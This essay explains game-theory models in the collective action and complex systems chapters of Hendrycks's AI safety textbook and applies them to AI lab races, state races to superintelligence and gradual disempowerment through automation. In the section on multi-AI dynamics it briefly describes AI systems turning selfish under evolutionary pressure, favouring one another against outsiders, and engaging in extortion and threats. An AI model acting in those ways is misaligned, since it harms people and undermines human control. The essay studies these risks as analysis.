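# Collective action problems and complex systems in the Center for AI Safety's textbook

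## The textbook, the papers before it and the idea of structural risk

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is a textbook on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks earlier developed GELU, a component of many neural networks, and MMLU, a widely used test of language models. Two of the book's eight chapters, on complex systems and collective action problems, draw on game theory and biology to explain how AI could cause harm even if nobody intends it or builds a faulty machine.

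Hendrycks is the only author on the cover, but he had a lot of help and writes that doing the work alone would have taken several years. Laura Hiscott and Max Heitmann made major contributions to the chapter on complex systems, as did Ivo Andrews, Sasha Cadariu, Avital Morris and David Lambert to the chapter on collective action.

The book is dated both 2024 and 2025. The Center for AI Safety put it online for free in spring 2024. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, sent at the end of May, the Center promised a print edition within a year. Hendrycks posted the full text to the preprint server arXiv on 1 November 2024 and revised it two weeks later. The copyright page of the print edition, from CRC Press, gives 2025. But the German bookseller Schweitzer lists 31 December 2024 as the hardcover's release date, and the citation Hendrycks recommends on the book's website also gives 2024.

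The Center also uses the book to teach a free online course, which it announced in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the post that launched the book. The course was to run from July to October 2024, with nine weeks of small-group discussion and a four-week project. By June 2025, over 500 students had taken the course, according to *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025), a message promoting the book to a mailing list.

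### Aims and arrangement

Hendrycks assumes no prior study of AI or philosophy. Formulas appear in a few places, but readers should be able to follow the main points without them. Taylor & Francis, which owns CRC Press, markets *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* to upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates.

Hendrycks argues in the introduction that most people think about AI risk with models they have never spelled out, and that those models affect what they do about it. Someone who pictures the danger as a malfunction will look for a fix inside the machine. The book is meant to replace such pictures with "explicit, time-tested models" from engineering, economics, biology and other fields. The models were tested in those fields, though, and whether an AI company or a population of AI systems meets their assumptions varies from model to model.

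The book concentrates on large and sometimes irreversible harms from more advanced AI systems. Hendrycks gives little space to misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage because he thinks other authors have covered them well.

The textbook has three parts. "AI and Societal-Scale Risks" surveys the dangers and explains how modern AI works. "Safety" covers individual systems and the organisations that run them, and ends with the complex-systems chapter. "Ethics and Society" covers machine ethics, collective action and governance. The collective action chapter is the longest in the book at 84 pages, and the complex-systems chapter is the shortest at 41.

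Chapter 1 divides catastrophic risks into four categories and gives a one-word cause for each. The introduction pairs each category with a later chapter, though Hendrycks calls the pairing imperfect.

| Category in Chapter 1 | Kind of cause | Chapter with the fuller treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | 8, Governance |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | 7, Collective Action Problems |
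| Organizational risks | Accidental | 4, Safety Engineering |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | 3, Single-Agent Safety |

Complex systems do not have their own row. Hendrycks presents the chapter on them as a vocabulary for many kinds of systems, including neural networks and societies.

### Earlier papers

Several of the book's themes first appeared in papers and posts that Hendrycks wrote, mostly with colleagues, between 2021 and 2023.

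- Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, set out four research problems: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering systems, and reducing the hazards of deployment. They already warned that competition could push companies and regulators into shortcuts, and cited Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.
- Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) wrote a series of posts under the name Pragmatic AI Safety, which included an introduction to complex systems. The fifth post, *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, came out on 10 June 2022.
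- Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied hazard analysis and systems safety to existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The phrase "time-tested concepts" is already in their abstract.
- Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the evolutionary argument that returns in the last part of Chapter 7.
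- Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, introduced the four categories in the table above. Chapter 1 of the book follows this paper closely, often word for word, but drops the practical suggestions that went with each category.

### Structural risk

The word "structural", which Chapter 1 applies to AI races, was already used in AI policy. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting every danger from AI into misuse or accident. They argued that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, where a person abused the technology or a system misbehaved. They proposed also asking whether the danger would have been much the same if one person or company had behaved better. If so, its source lies in the situation that all of them faced. Structural risk, in this sense, comes from how actors and systems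 interact, rather than from one faulty system or one malicious person.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the idea with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More engineers or better ones might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

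The technology can also influence the situation. If AI made it possible to track missile submarines that were previously safe from attack, a state might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. This could happen even if every system worked as designed and the fighting involved no AI.

The Uber case also shows how blurred the category is, since it was an accident that competitive pressure helped to cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, similarly says that a class of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe speak of a structural "perspective", which is probably the safer way to use the term. For any risk, one can ask how much of it would remain if a single actor reformed. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) explores the concept further in connection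 with the rapid integration of advanced AI.

### The redwoods

Hendrycks opens Chapter 7 with everyday cases of the same kind, the most useful of which is a forest. In the Rockefeller Forest in northern California, the trees average more than 350 feet. A redwood benefits from height only by escaping its neighbours' shade, and growing so tall uses up resources and makes the tree more likely to break. If every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same sunlight, use far fewer resources and be less likely to break. But nothing can hold all the trees to a lower height, so each keeps growing to stay out of the others' shade. Hendrycks takes the example from Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986).

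Game theory has exact terms for this problem. An agent is anything whose choices the theory models, such as a person, a firm, a state, an AI system or, in this case, a tree. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. The theory usually assumes that agents are self-interested, meaning that each considers only its own payoff, and rational, meaning that each acts as though it were maximising that payoff. Trees don't make decisions, but evolution favoured the ones that reached the light, so their growth resembles a choice.

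Hendrycks gives no payoffs for the forest, so the ones here are invented to make the other terms easy to check. Two neighbouring trees can each be short (150 feet) or tall (350 feet). The pair receives light worth 10 units. Trees of equal height get 5 units each. If one is taller, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Growing the extra 200 feet subtracts 3 units from a tree's payoff. In each cell below, tree A's payoff comes first and tree B's second.

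| | B short | B tall |
|---|---|---|
| **A short** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **A tall** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the table, if tree B is short, tree A gets 6 by growing tall and 5 by staying short. If B is tall, A gets 2 by growing tall and 1 by staying short. Growing tall is better for A in both cases, which makes it a **dominant strategy**, a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do. Tree B has the same payoffs, so both grow tall and end up with 2 each.

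That outcome is a **Nash equilibrium**, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A tree that shrank while its neighbour stayed tall would fall from 2 to 1. Hendrycks gives this definition, but first says, more loosely, that neither player would want to switch even if the other did. That describes dominance, a stronger condition, and many games have Nash equilibria without any dominant strategy.

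The outcome is also **Pareto inefficient**, which means that some change could benefit at least one agent and harm none. Moving from two tall trees to two short ones would raise both payoffs from 2 to 5. Pareto efficiency is a weak standard and doesn't measure fairness. An outcome with one tall tree and one short tree, with payoffs of 6 and 1, is efficient because any change would lower the tall tree's payoff. The standard also counts only the agents in the game, so it ignores the loss to people who travel to California to see 350-foot redwoods.

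Competition alone does not produce this outcome. In the invented game, overtopping a short neighbour brings 4 extra units of light, and matching a tall one saves 4. The trees race because growing the extra height uses only 3. If it used 5, staying short would be better whatever the neighbour did, and the forest would stay low. So anyone who applies the model to a real race has to show, beyond a resemblance to the redwoods, that competing gains or saves each side more than it uses, whatever the other side does.

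Hendrycks sees the same structure in overwork and in arms races. People work longer hours than they would like to keep up with rivals for a limited number of prestigious positions, and states buy weapons with money they could have spent on schools. In each case, competitors give up something they value to compete for something limited, and those who refuse lose out to the rest. They end up with no more of what they competed for than before, and they have lost what they gave up. Hendrycks credits this pattern to *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

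### Steering each agent and steering the system

Hendrycks concludes from these cases: "Steering each agent ≠ steering the system." On this view, even if every AI system were loyal and every human operator well-intentioned, their interactions could still produce results that none of them wants. The forest example supports this claim for agents loyal to different sides. If two rival companies each had an AI system that served it perfectly, each system would be in the position of a redwood.

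Hendrycks goes further and says that a good outcome is not guaranteed even if all the agents, human and AI, share a common set of goals. The redwood example does not support this claim. If each tree cared about the combined payoff of the pair, staying short would be worth 10 rather than 7 beside a short neighbour, and 7 rather than 4 beside a tall one. Staying short would become the dominant strategy, and the race would stop. Hendrycks's traffic jam example comes closer to showing how agents with truly common goals could still fail. Everybody in the queue would do better if all the cars pulled away at the same moment and at the same rate, but the drivers cannot synchronise without an outside signal, so each waits for the car in front. A shared goal does not solve this coordination problem.

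Chapter 7 sorts the resulting dangers into two groups, a division that Hendrycks describes as crude.

**Multi-human dynamics** are risks from interactions among the people, companies and states that develop and adopt AI. Developers may cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind one another, and states may rush hazardous military systems into service. The larger worry is that competition leads humanity to gradually hand power to AI systems until it cannot take that power back. Warnings may do little to stop this. A government can accept that a weapon might fail catastrophically and still build it if it thinks it would otherwise lose a war.

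**Multi-AI dynamics** are risks from interactions with and among AI systems that act with less and less human oversight. Hendrycks names three such risks. Evolutionary pressure may favour selfish systems and set parts of a system against the whole. The mechanisms that help AI systems cooperate with one another may also encourage favouritism and hostility to outsiders. AI systems may also come into open conflict, with extortion and threats on an extreme scale.

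When the book came out, the evidence for the multi-human group was the many past races between companies and between states, applied to a new technology. For the multi-AI group, Hendrycks relied mostly on theory and on analogies with animals and human societies, and wrote about autonomous AI systems largely in the future tense. The chapter's page on the book's website, *Collective Action Problems*, now also lists *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, as further reading.

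## The Prisoner's Dilemma, free riding and the automated economy

The invented game between two redwoods is a **Prisoner's Dilemma**, a two-player game in which defecting is dominant, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Hendrycks introduces it with the story behind the name. Alice and Bob are caught breaking into a house and held in separate cells. The police can prove trespassing, but they need one suspect's testimony to convict the other of planning a burglary, so they offer both the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. If both confess, each serves three years. If neither confesses, each serves one year.

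Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, with Alice's listed first.

| | Bob silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice silent** | −1, −1 | −8, 0 |
| **Alice confesses** | 0, −8 | −3, −3 |

Confessing saves Alice one year if Bob stays silent and five if he confesses. Bob faces the same choice, so confessing is the dominant strategy for both, and they serve three years each when they could have served one if both had stayed silent.

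Hendrycks also uses the game to explain negative campaigning and price wars. If two shopkeepers undercut each other, both end up with lower profits and about as many customers as before. The customers, like the visitors to the redwoods, are not players, but they benefit from the lower prices, which is why governments usually forbid shopkeepers to end a price war by fixing prices.

### Punishment and altruism

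Criminal gangs deal with the prisoners' problem by threatening informers. Hendrycks models this by adding three years to the sentence of anyone who confesses.

| | Bob silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice silent** | −1, −1 | −8, −3 |
| **Alice confesses** | −3, −8 | −6, −6 |

If Bob stays silent, Alice now does better to stay silent too, serving one year instead of three. If Bob confesses, she still does better to confess, serving six years instead of eight. The game has become a **Stag Hunt**, which has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each player cooperates only if they expect the other to.

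The punishment makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual silence and mutual confession are both equilibria, and a suspect who alone departs from either one serves two more years. Alice should therefore stay silent only if she thinks Bob is more likely than not to do the same. A heavier punishment would help. With four extra years for confessing, a one-in-four chance of Bob's silence would be enough, and with more than five, silence would be her better choice whatever Bob did. With less than one extra year, the dilemma would remain.

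Hendrycks's other remedy is to make the players more altruistic. He writes that suspects who cared about each other's sentences as much as their own would converge on cooperation, but this doesn't follow from his numbers. Suppose Alice and Bob both want to minimise the total number of years served. If Bob stays silent, the total is two years when Alice also stays silent and eight when she confesses. If Bob confesses, the total is eight years when Alice stays silent and six when she confesses too. So two perfectly altruistic suspects are also in a Stag Hunt, and if each expects the other to confess, both will. This is better support than the redwoods for Hendrycks's claim that shared goals do not guarantee a good outcome.

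### Two labs and a disaster

Hendrycks treats competition between AI developers as a game of this kind. Whether it is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on payoffs nobody has measured, and a hypothetical example shows how much small differences in them matter.

Two labs compete for a prize worth 10. Each can be careful or race. If they make the same choice, they get 5 each, and if only one races, that lab takes all 10. Racing can also cause a disaster in which each lab loses 50. The probability of disaster is zero if both are careful, p if one races and q if both do. A lab's payoff is its share of the prize minus 50 times the probability of disaster.

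| | Other lab careful | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 5 | −50p |
| **Race** | 10 − 50p | 5 − 50q |

Three pairs of probabilities produce three different games.

| p | q | Both careful | Race alone | Careful alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 5 | 4 | −6 | −4 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 5 | 4 | −6 | −7 | Care is dominant |

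With the lowest risks, racing is better whatever the other lab does, so both labs race and get 0 when they could each have had 5. In the Stag Hunt, racing is worse than being careful if the other lab is careful (4 against 5), but a lab that expects its rival to race should race too (−4 against −6). It should be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. In the last case, a lab does better to be careful even if its rival races, because racing too would add another 12 percentage points of risk.

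Racing always wins a lab 5 more of the prize. It adds p to the risk if the rival is careful and q − p if the rival is also racing, and it is worthwhile if the added risk is below 0.10. Each lab's choice depends on the danger that its own racing adds, which can be small even when the total danger is high. A fourth possibility is the game known as Chicken, in which each lab wants to race only if the other does not, as when p is 0.05 and q is 0.20.

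The labs may also disagree about the risks. If one lab is optimistic and believes the first row of the table, it will race whatever happens. A rival that believes the second row will also race if it knows the first lab will.

### Which game is AI competition?

Early work on this question was cautious. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competition between AI companies could create a collective action problem, where each actor does what is best for itself and the group ends up worse off than it could be. They left open how far this depends on who is developing AI, how many developers there are and what they are building.

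Later writers applied the question to states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, or towards superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma before arguing against it. On that view, if one state stops while its rival continues, the rival wins the contest for global power. Critics of a moratorium reason the same way. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that shortly after a public call to prohibit superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a path to it, with over $53 billion of investment.

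The threat of catastrophe does not necessarily change this. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe falls on all the players, so it cancels out when each compares its options, and each acts on its fear of coming second. In the two-lab example, this is the case where q equals p. A lab whose rival is already racing then adds no risk by joining in, so it would gain 5 by racing even if a disaster meant a loss of 5,000.

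But if a lab's rival is careful, the harm from a disaster does not cancel out, because the lab's own racing would create the danger. When the possible disaster is very large, the labs face a full Prisoner's Dilemma only if somebody else, perhaps a third lab or another state, will race regardless. That isn't far-fetched. The more reckless competitors there are, the less difference one lab's restraint makes.

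Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to build superintelligence is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, even on the racers' own assumptions. They accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. From this they conclude that rivals might attack a project before it finished, that losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it, and that even a controlled system would give a few people within that state enough power to end democracy. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt.

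In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed matrix fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, restraint is dominant.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman infer that checks on compliance could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect. They add that a state needs less confidence in its rival's restraint as the gap between the payoffs from mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. This is true only if the extra harm depends on the state's own decision to race. Harm that a rival's racing would cause in any case widens the gap without reducing the confidence needed.

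Katzke and Futerman also give an example that favours racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. The disagreement is therefore about what a state would do if its rival had reliably given up. A supporter of racing could say that the winner would then have time to be careful, and that much of the danger comes from haste. Katzke and Futerman's worry about power at home would remain even with that extra time.

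Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which the answer varies. Two states, one of them ahead, can race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can be greater than that. If the states see this harm as small, both race, especially when they are evenly matched. If they see it as greater, they can be in a Stag Hunt, and if they see it as greater still, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller or when there is more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

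Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a mutual pause currently looks limited, but think it is growing because experts and the public have become more worried. They rely mostly on open letters and opinion polls, which are only indirect evidence of what governments believe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.

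Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also looked for conditions that favour cooperation. Roussel and colleagues credit *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) with combining the two readings in a single model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a race model to include cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

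"The AI race" probably involves more than one game. Two companies rushing out their next products, each with a small chance of causing a disaster, may well be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if two governments both believe superintelligence could kill everyone, they are more likely to be in a Stag Hunt, where reassuring each other could help a great deal.

### Free riding

Hendrycks turns to collective action problems, which involve more than two players. His first example is a group project in which some members leave the work to the rest. **Free riding** means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. In the table below, b is what each member receives if everyone else contributes, and c is what a member gives up by contributing.

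| | Everyone else contributes | Everyone else free rides |
|---|---|---|
| **You contribute** | b − c | −c |
| **You free ride** | b | 0 |

Free riding is better by c in both columns. If all the members follow this reasoning, each gets 0, which is worse than b − c if b is larger than c.

The table omits the contributor's own share of the benefit, so someone who contributes alone gets −c. That share is close to zero for one citizen in a country of millions, but it may be substantial for one of three large AI labs.

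To repair the omission, suppose each contribution produces a benefit worth v to the whole group, shared equally among its n members. A contributor gets v/n back, so contributing changes their payoff by v/n − c, whatever the others do. Free riding is dominant only if v/n is less than c, and it harms the group only if v is greater than c.

Let v be 12 and c be 3. In a group of 100, a contributor gives up 3 and gets back 0.12, so nobody contributes, even though each contribution would be worth four times what the contributor gives up. In a group of three, a contributor gets back 4, so each member contributes even if the other two do nothing. In a group of five, a contributor gets back only 2.4, so again nobody contributes.

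The economist Mancur Olson made this point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups and groups with one member who gets much of the benefit find it easier to provide for themselves. If one member of the group of 100 received half of each contribution's value, that member would get back 6 for every 3 contributed and would pay without any help. In AI, a leading lab with much to lose from a disaster might fund safety research that all its rivals could use. In the two-lab case where taking care is the dominant strategy, each lab's own loss is likewise enough to deter it from carelessness.

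Hendrycks applies the model to pandemics, climate change and voting, though it fits some of his examples better than others. He lists vaccination among the public health measures that people were tempted to leave to others during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a vaccine also protects the person who gets it, so for many people it was worth having whatever their neighbours did. Driving less to protect the climate fits the model better, since almost all the benefit goes to others.

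His remedies are mutual coercion (social norms and reputation) and external coercion (laws and sanctions). Both raise the payoff from contributing or lower the payoff from free riding. In the simple table, any penalty for free riding larger than c makes contributing the dominant strategy.

Hendrycks describes a collective action problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma that a group plays repeatedly, but his table and his argument that free riding is dominant cover only a single round. In a repeated game, players can respond to what others did before, which sometimes makes cooperation stable, so a choice that is dominant in one round need not be dominant in the whole game.

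### Shared resources

Fisheries and forests present a similar problem, except that whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Hendrycks calls these common pool resource problems and uses "collapse" to mean catastrophic depletion.

Suppose ten boats fish a lake. An extra tonne of fish earns a boat 1 now and reduces the value of future catches by 3, a loss that all ten boats share equally. The boat that takes the extra tonne gains 1 and loses only 0.3. If all ten do it, each gains 1 and loses 3. The crews might still empty the lake even if they understand this, because each boat gains from taking its own extra tonne.

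Users of a shared resource don't always deplete it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed pastures and irrigation water for centuries under their own rules, backed by monitoring and graduated penalties. Hendrycks's model applies most clearly where users have no such rules and no practical way to make them.

Hendrycks warns that handing these resources to AI systems would not solve the problem, because the systems would inherit the incentives of the people they represent. This holds if each boat has its own AI system, but a single system managing the lake for all ten boats would count the full loss of 3 and leave the extra fish alone. The crews would then have to agree on who controls that system, which is a harder problem.

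### The argument for an autonomous economy

Hendrycks uses the free-rider model to explain how competition between companies could lead to an **autonomous economy**, his term for an economy run by AI systems that people can no longer steer. Keeping human workers counts as contributing, and automating their jobs counts as free riding. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems come to outperform the average person at more and more jobs, from personal assistant to senior executive.
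2. A firm that automates gains on rivals that do not, and a firm that does not automate loses ground to rivals that do. Automating is therefore each firm's dominant strategy.
3. All the firms would nevertheless prefer that the economy did not become autonomous.
4. Each round of automation makes it harder to turn back, because firms rely more on AI systems.
5. After enough rounds people can no longer intervene, and the economy may produce terrible results even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

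The first step is a forecast about technology. The second assumes that firms that use AI will use it to replace people, and the evidence for that is weak so far. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reviews the American data. About a fifth of firms use AI, by the Census Bureau's conservative estimate. Only 5% of firms report any effect on their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. In one study, firms that adopted AI had 10% more employees two years later, though this may be because thriving firms buy more AI. Young graduates may be an exception, since hiring in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen. SIEPR cautions that new technologies often take years to change how firms work, so these figures do not rule out Hendrycks's forecast.

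A formal model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives the second step more support. It starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves s, the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI system. The laid-off worker spends less, and the firms in that sector together lose ℓ in sales. With N similar firms, the one that automated bears only ℓ/N of the loss, so it gains by automating whenever s is greater than ℓ/N, whatever its rivals do.

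This example has five firms, with s = 4 and ℓ = 6, and all jobs are equally easy to automate. The table gives one firm's change in profit per job, compared with a world in which nobody automates. The numbers are invented, but they follow the model's equations.

| | Four rivals keep their workers | Four rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps its workers** | 0 | −4.8 |
| **Firm automates** | 2.8 | −2 |

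This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which all five firms automate and all five lose 2 per job. A promise not to automate would be worthless, because each firm would gain by breaking it. A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the whole loss of 6, so more competition makes the problem worse.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compared six policies and found that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. The tax must equal the loss a firm imposes on its rivals, here 4.8 per job. Automating alone would then lower a firm's profit by 2 instead of raising it by 2.8, and keeping workers would be dominant. The three-year punishment in the prisoners' game was too small to make cooperation dominant. A universal basic income would not change a firm's choice, because it raises profits equally whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits would not change it either, because it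 reduces the profit from both options in the same proportion.

### Would firms regret it?

The third step of Hendrycks's argument is more doubtful. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model where all jobs are equally easy to automate, firms regret automating only if the saving, s, is less than the lost sales, ℓ. As AI gets cheaper, s approaches the full wage, while ℓ cannot exceed the wage. In one of their illustrations, AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income in the sector and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income. The saving is then 70% of the wage and the lost sales are 35%.

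With those figures, and if all jobs are equally easy to automate, every firm earns more when all of them automate, though workers lose. If some jobs are harder to automate than others, firms still automate more than is good for them. In a market with very many firms, they automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly. But the harm in this model is lost sales and doesn't involve anyone losing control.

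The third step holds only if the people who run firms see the loss of human control as a harm to themselves that outweighs their profits. Some surely do, but a danger that is decades away and affects everyone may not count for much in a decision about next year's budget. If it doesn't, the firms are not trapped, and the harm falls on people outside the game, as it does when a factory pollutes a river.

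This difference affects whether firms will support regulation. Firms in a Prisoner's Dilemma should welcome a rule that binds all of them, whereas firms that profit at other people's expense will oppose it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies building AI already have an incentive to resist some kinds of regulation.

### Could people turn back?

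Hendrycks's fourth step requires the cost of returning to human labour to rise as automation spreads, but he asserts this without modelling it. In the free-rider table, reversal doesn't get harder from one round to the next, because b and c stay the same and a penalty large enough to work in the first round would also work in the fiftieth. The firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model choose only once, so it has no later round in which reversal could be harder.

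Kulveit and colleagues suggest several reasons why it might rise. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and the skills disappear before AI can do the work. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising to protect it. And a government that gets its revenue from taxing AI profits depends less on its citizens' work or consent. They compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their people.

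Their argument is broader than Hendrycks's. They hold that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to function. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. If AI systems replace people as workers, officials and artists, that dependence ends. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. In a milder version, people stay rich but lose influence over the economy. In the worst version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

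This is a problem for Hendrycks's remedy of external coercion, which relies on a government willing and able to act. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to fix the economy shifts the burden onto the state, which is under similar pressure to automate. If citizens came to live on government payments, for instance, the government would gain power over them that it lacked when it depended on their taxes.

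The researcher Tom Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own capital, receive its income, and be able to have AI systems invest it for them. This points to extreme inequality, but some people would remain in charge. Davidson also doubts that competition would force the most powerful to give up control. The leading states and AI companies are few, deal with each other repeatedly, and could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Because the process would be gradual, he expects people to understand it and respond to it better once it is under way.

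Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a sociological objection to the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in all of which each change reinforces the next. Jedlička finds no loops in their account that counteract these changes, such as protest, political movements or a shift in what people think of AI, and argues that many historical trends have reversed. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the outcome is inevitable, but it gives no reason to think that resistance would come in time. Jedlička also expects that the conflict could itself be very disruptive.

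Much depends on how many actors have to hold back. If a few dozen people in Washington, Beijing and the leading labs make the decisions that matter, each has a large stake in the result, and Olson's reasoning about small groups supports Davidson. But Davidson's own attempt at a convincing version of the threat includes about twenty frontier AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms that adapt those companies' models for sale. Any one of these firms could keep all its staff with almost no effect on the result.

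## Repeated games, tit-for-tat and extortion

Most of the games so far last one round, but companies and states deal with each other repeatedly, so a player who defects may suffer for it later. Hendrycks calls the repeated version the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and warns that repetition alone does not ensure cooperation. How much it helps depends on how likely the players are to meet again and what they expect of each other.

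### When a future makes cooperation worthwhile

Suppose the police keep catching Alice and Bob, and after each round there is a probability w of another. Bob is a **grudger**. He stays silent until Alice confesses, and from then on he confesses every time.

If Alice always stays silent, she serves one year per round. If w is the chance of another round, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so she expects to serve 1/(1 − w) years in all. If she confesses now, she goes free this time, but Bob will confess in every later round. Her best reply is then to confess too, which means three years per round, or an expected total of 3w/(1 − w) years. Silence is at least as good if 1 ≤ 3w, so cooperation holds if the chance of another round is at least one third. For example, if w is one half, she expects to serve two years if she stays silent and three if she confesses, but if w is one fifth,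 she expects to serve 1.25 years if she stays silent and 0.75 if she confesses.

The same reasoning applies to any Prisoner's Dilemma. The four payoffs are T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. A grudger's threat works if w is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/3 for the jail terms.

Later in the chapter, Hendrycks gives what looks like a different rule. He is discussing **direct reciprocity**, in which one agent helps another because it expects the favour to be returned, as when chimpanzees take turns grooming each other. Helping gives the partner a benefit b and costs the helper c, and Hendrycks writes that cooperation can evolve only if w > c/b. In this simpler game T is b, R is b − c and P is 0, so (T − R)/(T − P) is c/b. The two conditions are the same, except that at exact equality the player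 is indifferent. If a favour is worth three times what it costs, the threshold is again one third. (The book's payoff table for this game gives mutual cooperation as b − c/(1 − w). It should be (b − c)/(1 − w). As printed, cooperating with a cooperator would never be worthwhile.)

Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain. The table shows Alice's expected payoffs, in years of prison, if the chance of another round is 0.9.

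| | Bob is a grudger | Bob always confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is a grudger** | −10 | −35 |
| **Alice always confesses** | −27 | −30 |

Repetition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Alice should be a grudger if she thinks there is more than a 23% chance that Bob is one. If the chance of another round were only 50%, she would need to be 83% sure.

In the earlier example of two AI labs, the version with the lowest risks also has a threshold of one third. But the calculation assumes that no single round settles the contest. Two labs that release a product every few months can punish each other for carelessness. A lab that expects its next system to put it permanently ahead has no reason to fear retaliation, and a large enough disaster would leave no later rounds for retaliation.

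### A known last round

If Alice and Bob know which round is the last, the threat of later punishment no longer keeps them from confessing. Neither can punish the other for confessing in the final round, so both will confess. Each then has nothing to lose by confessing in the round before, because the other will confess in the last round anyway. The same argument applies to the round before that, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this reasoning **backward induction**.

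Hendrycks concludes that defection is "still the dominant strategy" when the players know how many times they will meet. That is too strong, because the other player can respond to earlier rounds. Suppose there are two rounds and Bob is a grudger. If Alice stays silent and then confesses, she serves one year in total. If she confesses both times, she goes free in the first round but serves three years for the second. Always defecting leaves her worse off against Bob, so it is not a dominant strategy.

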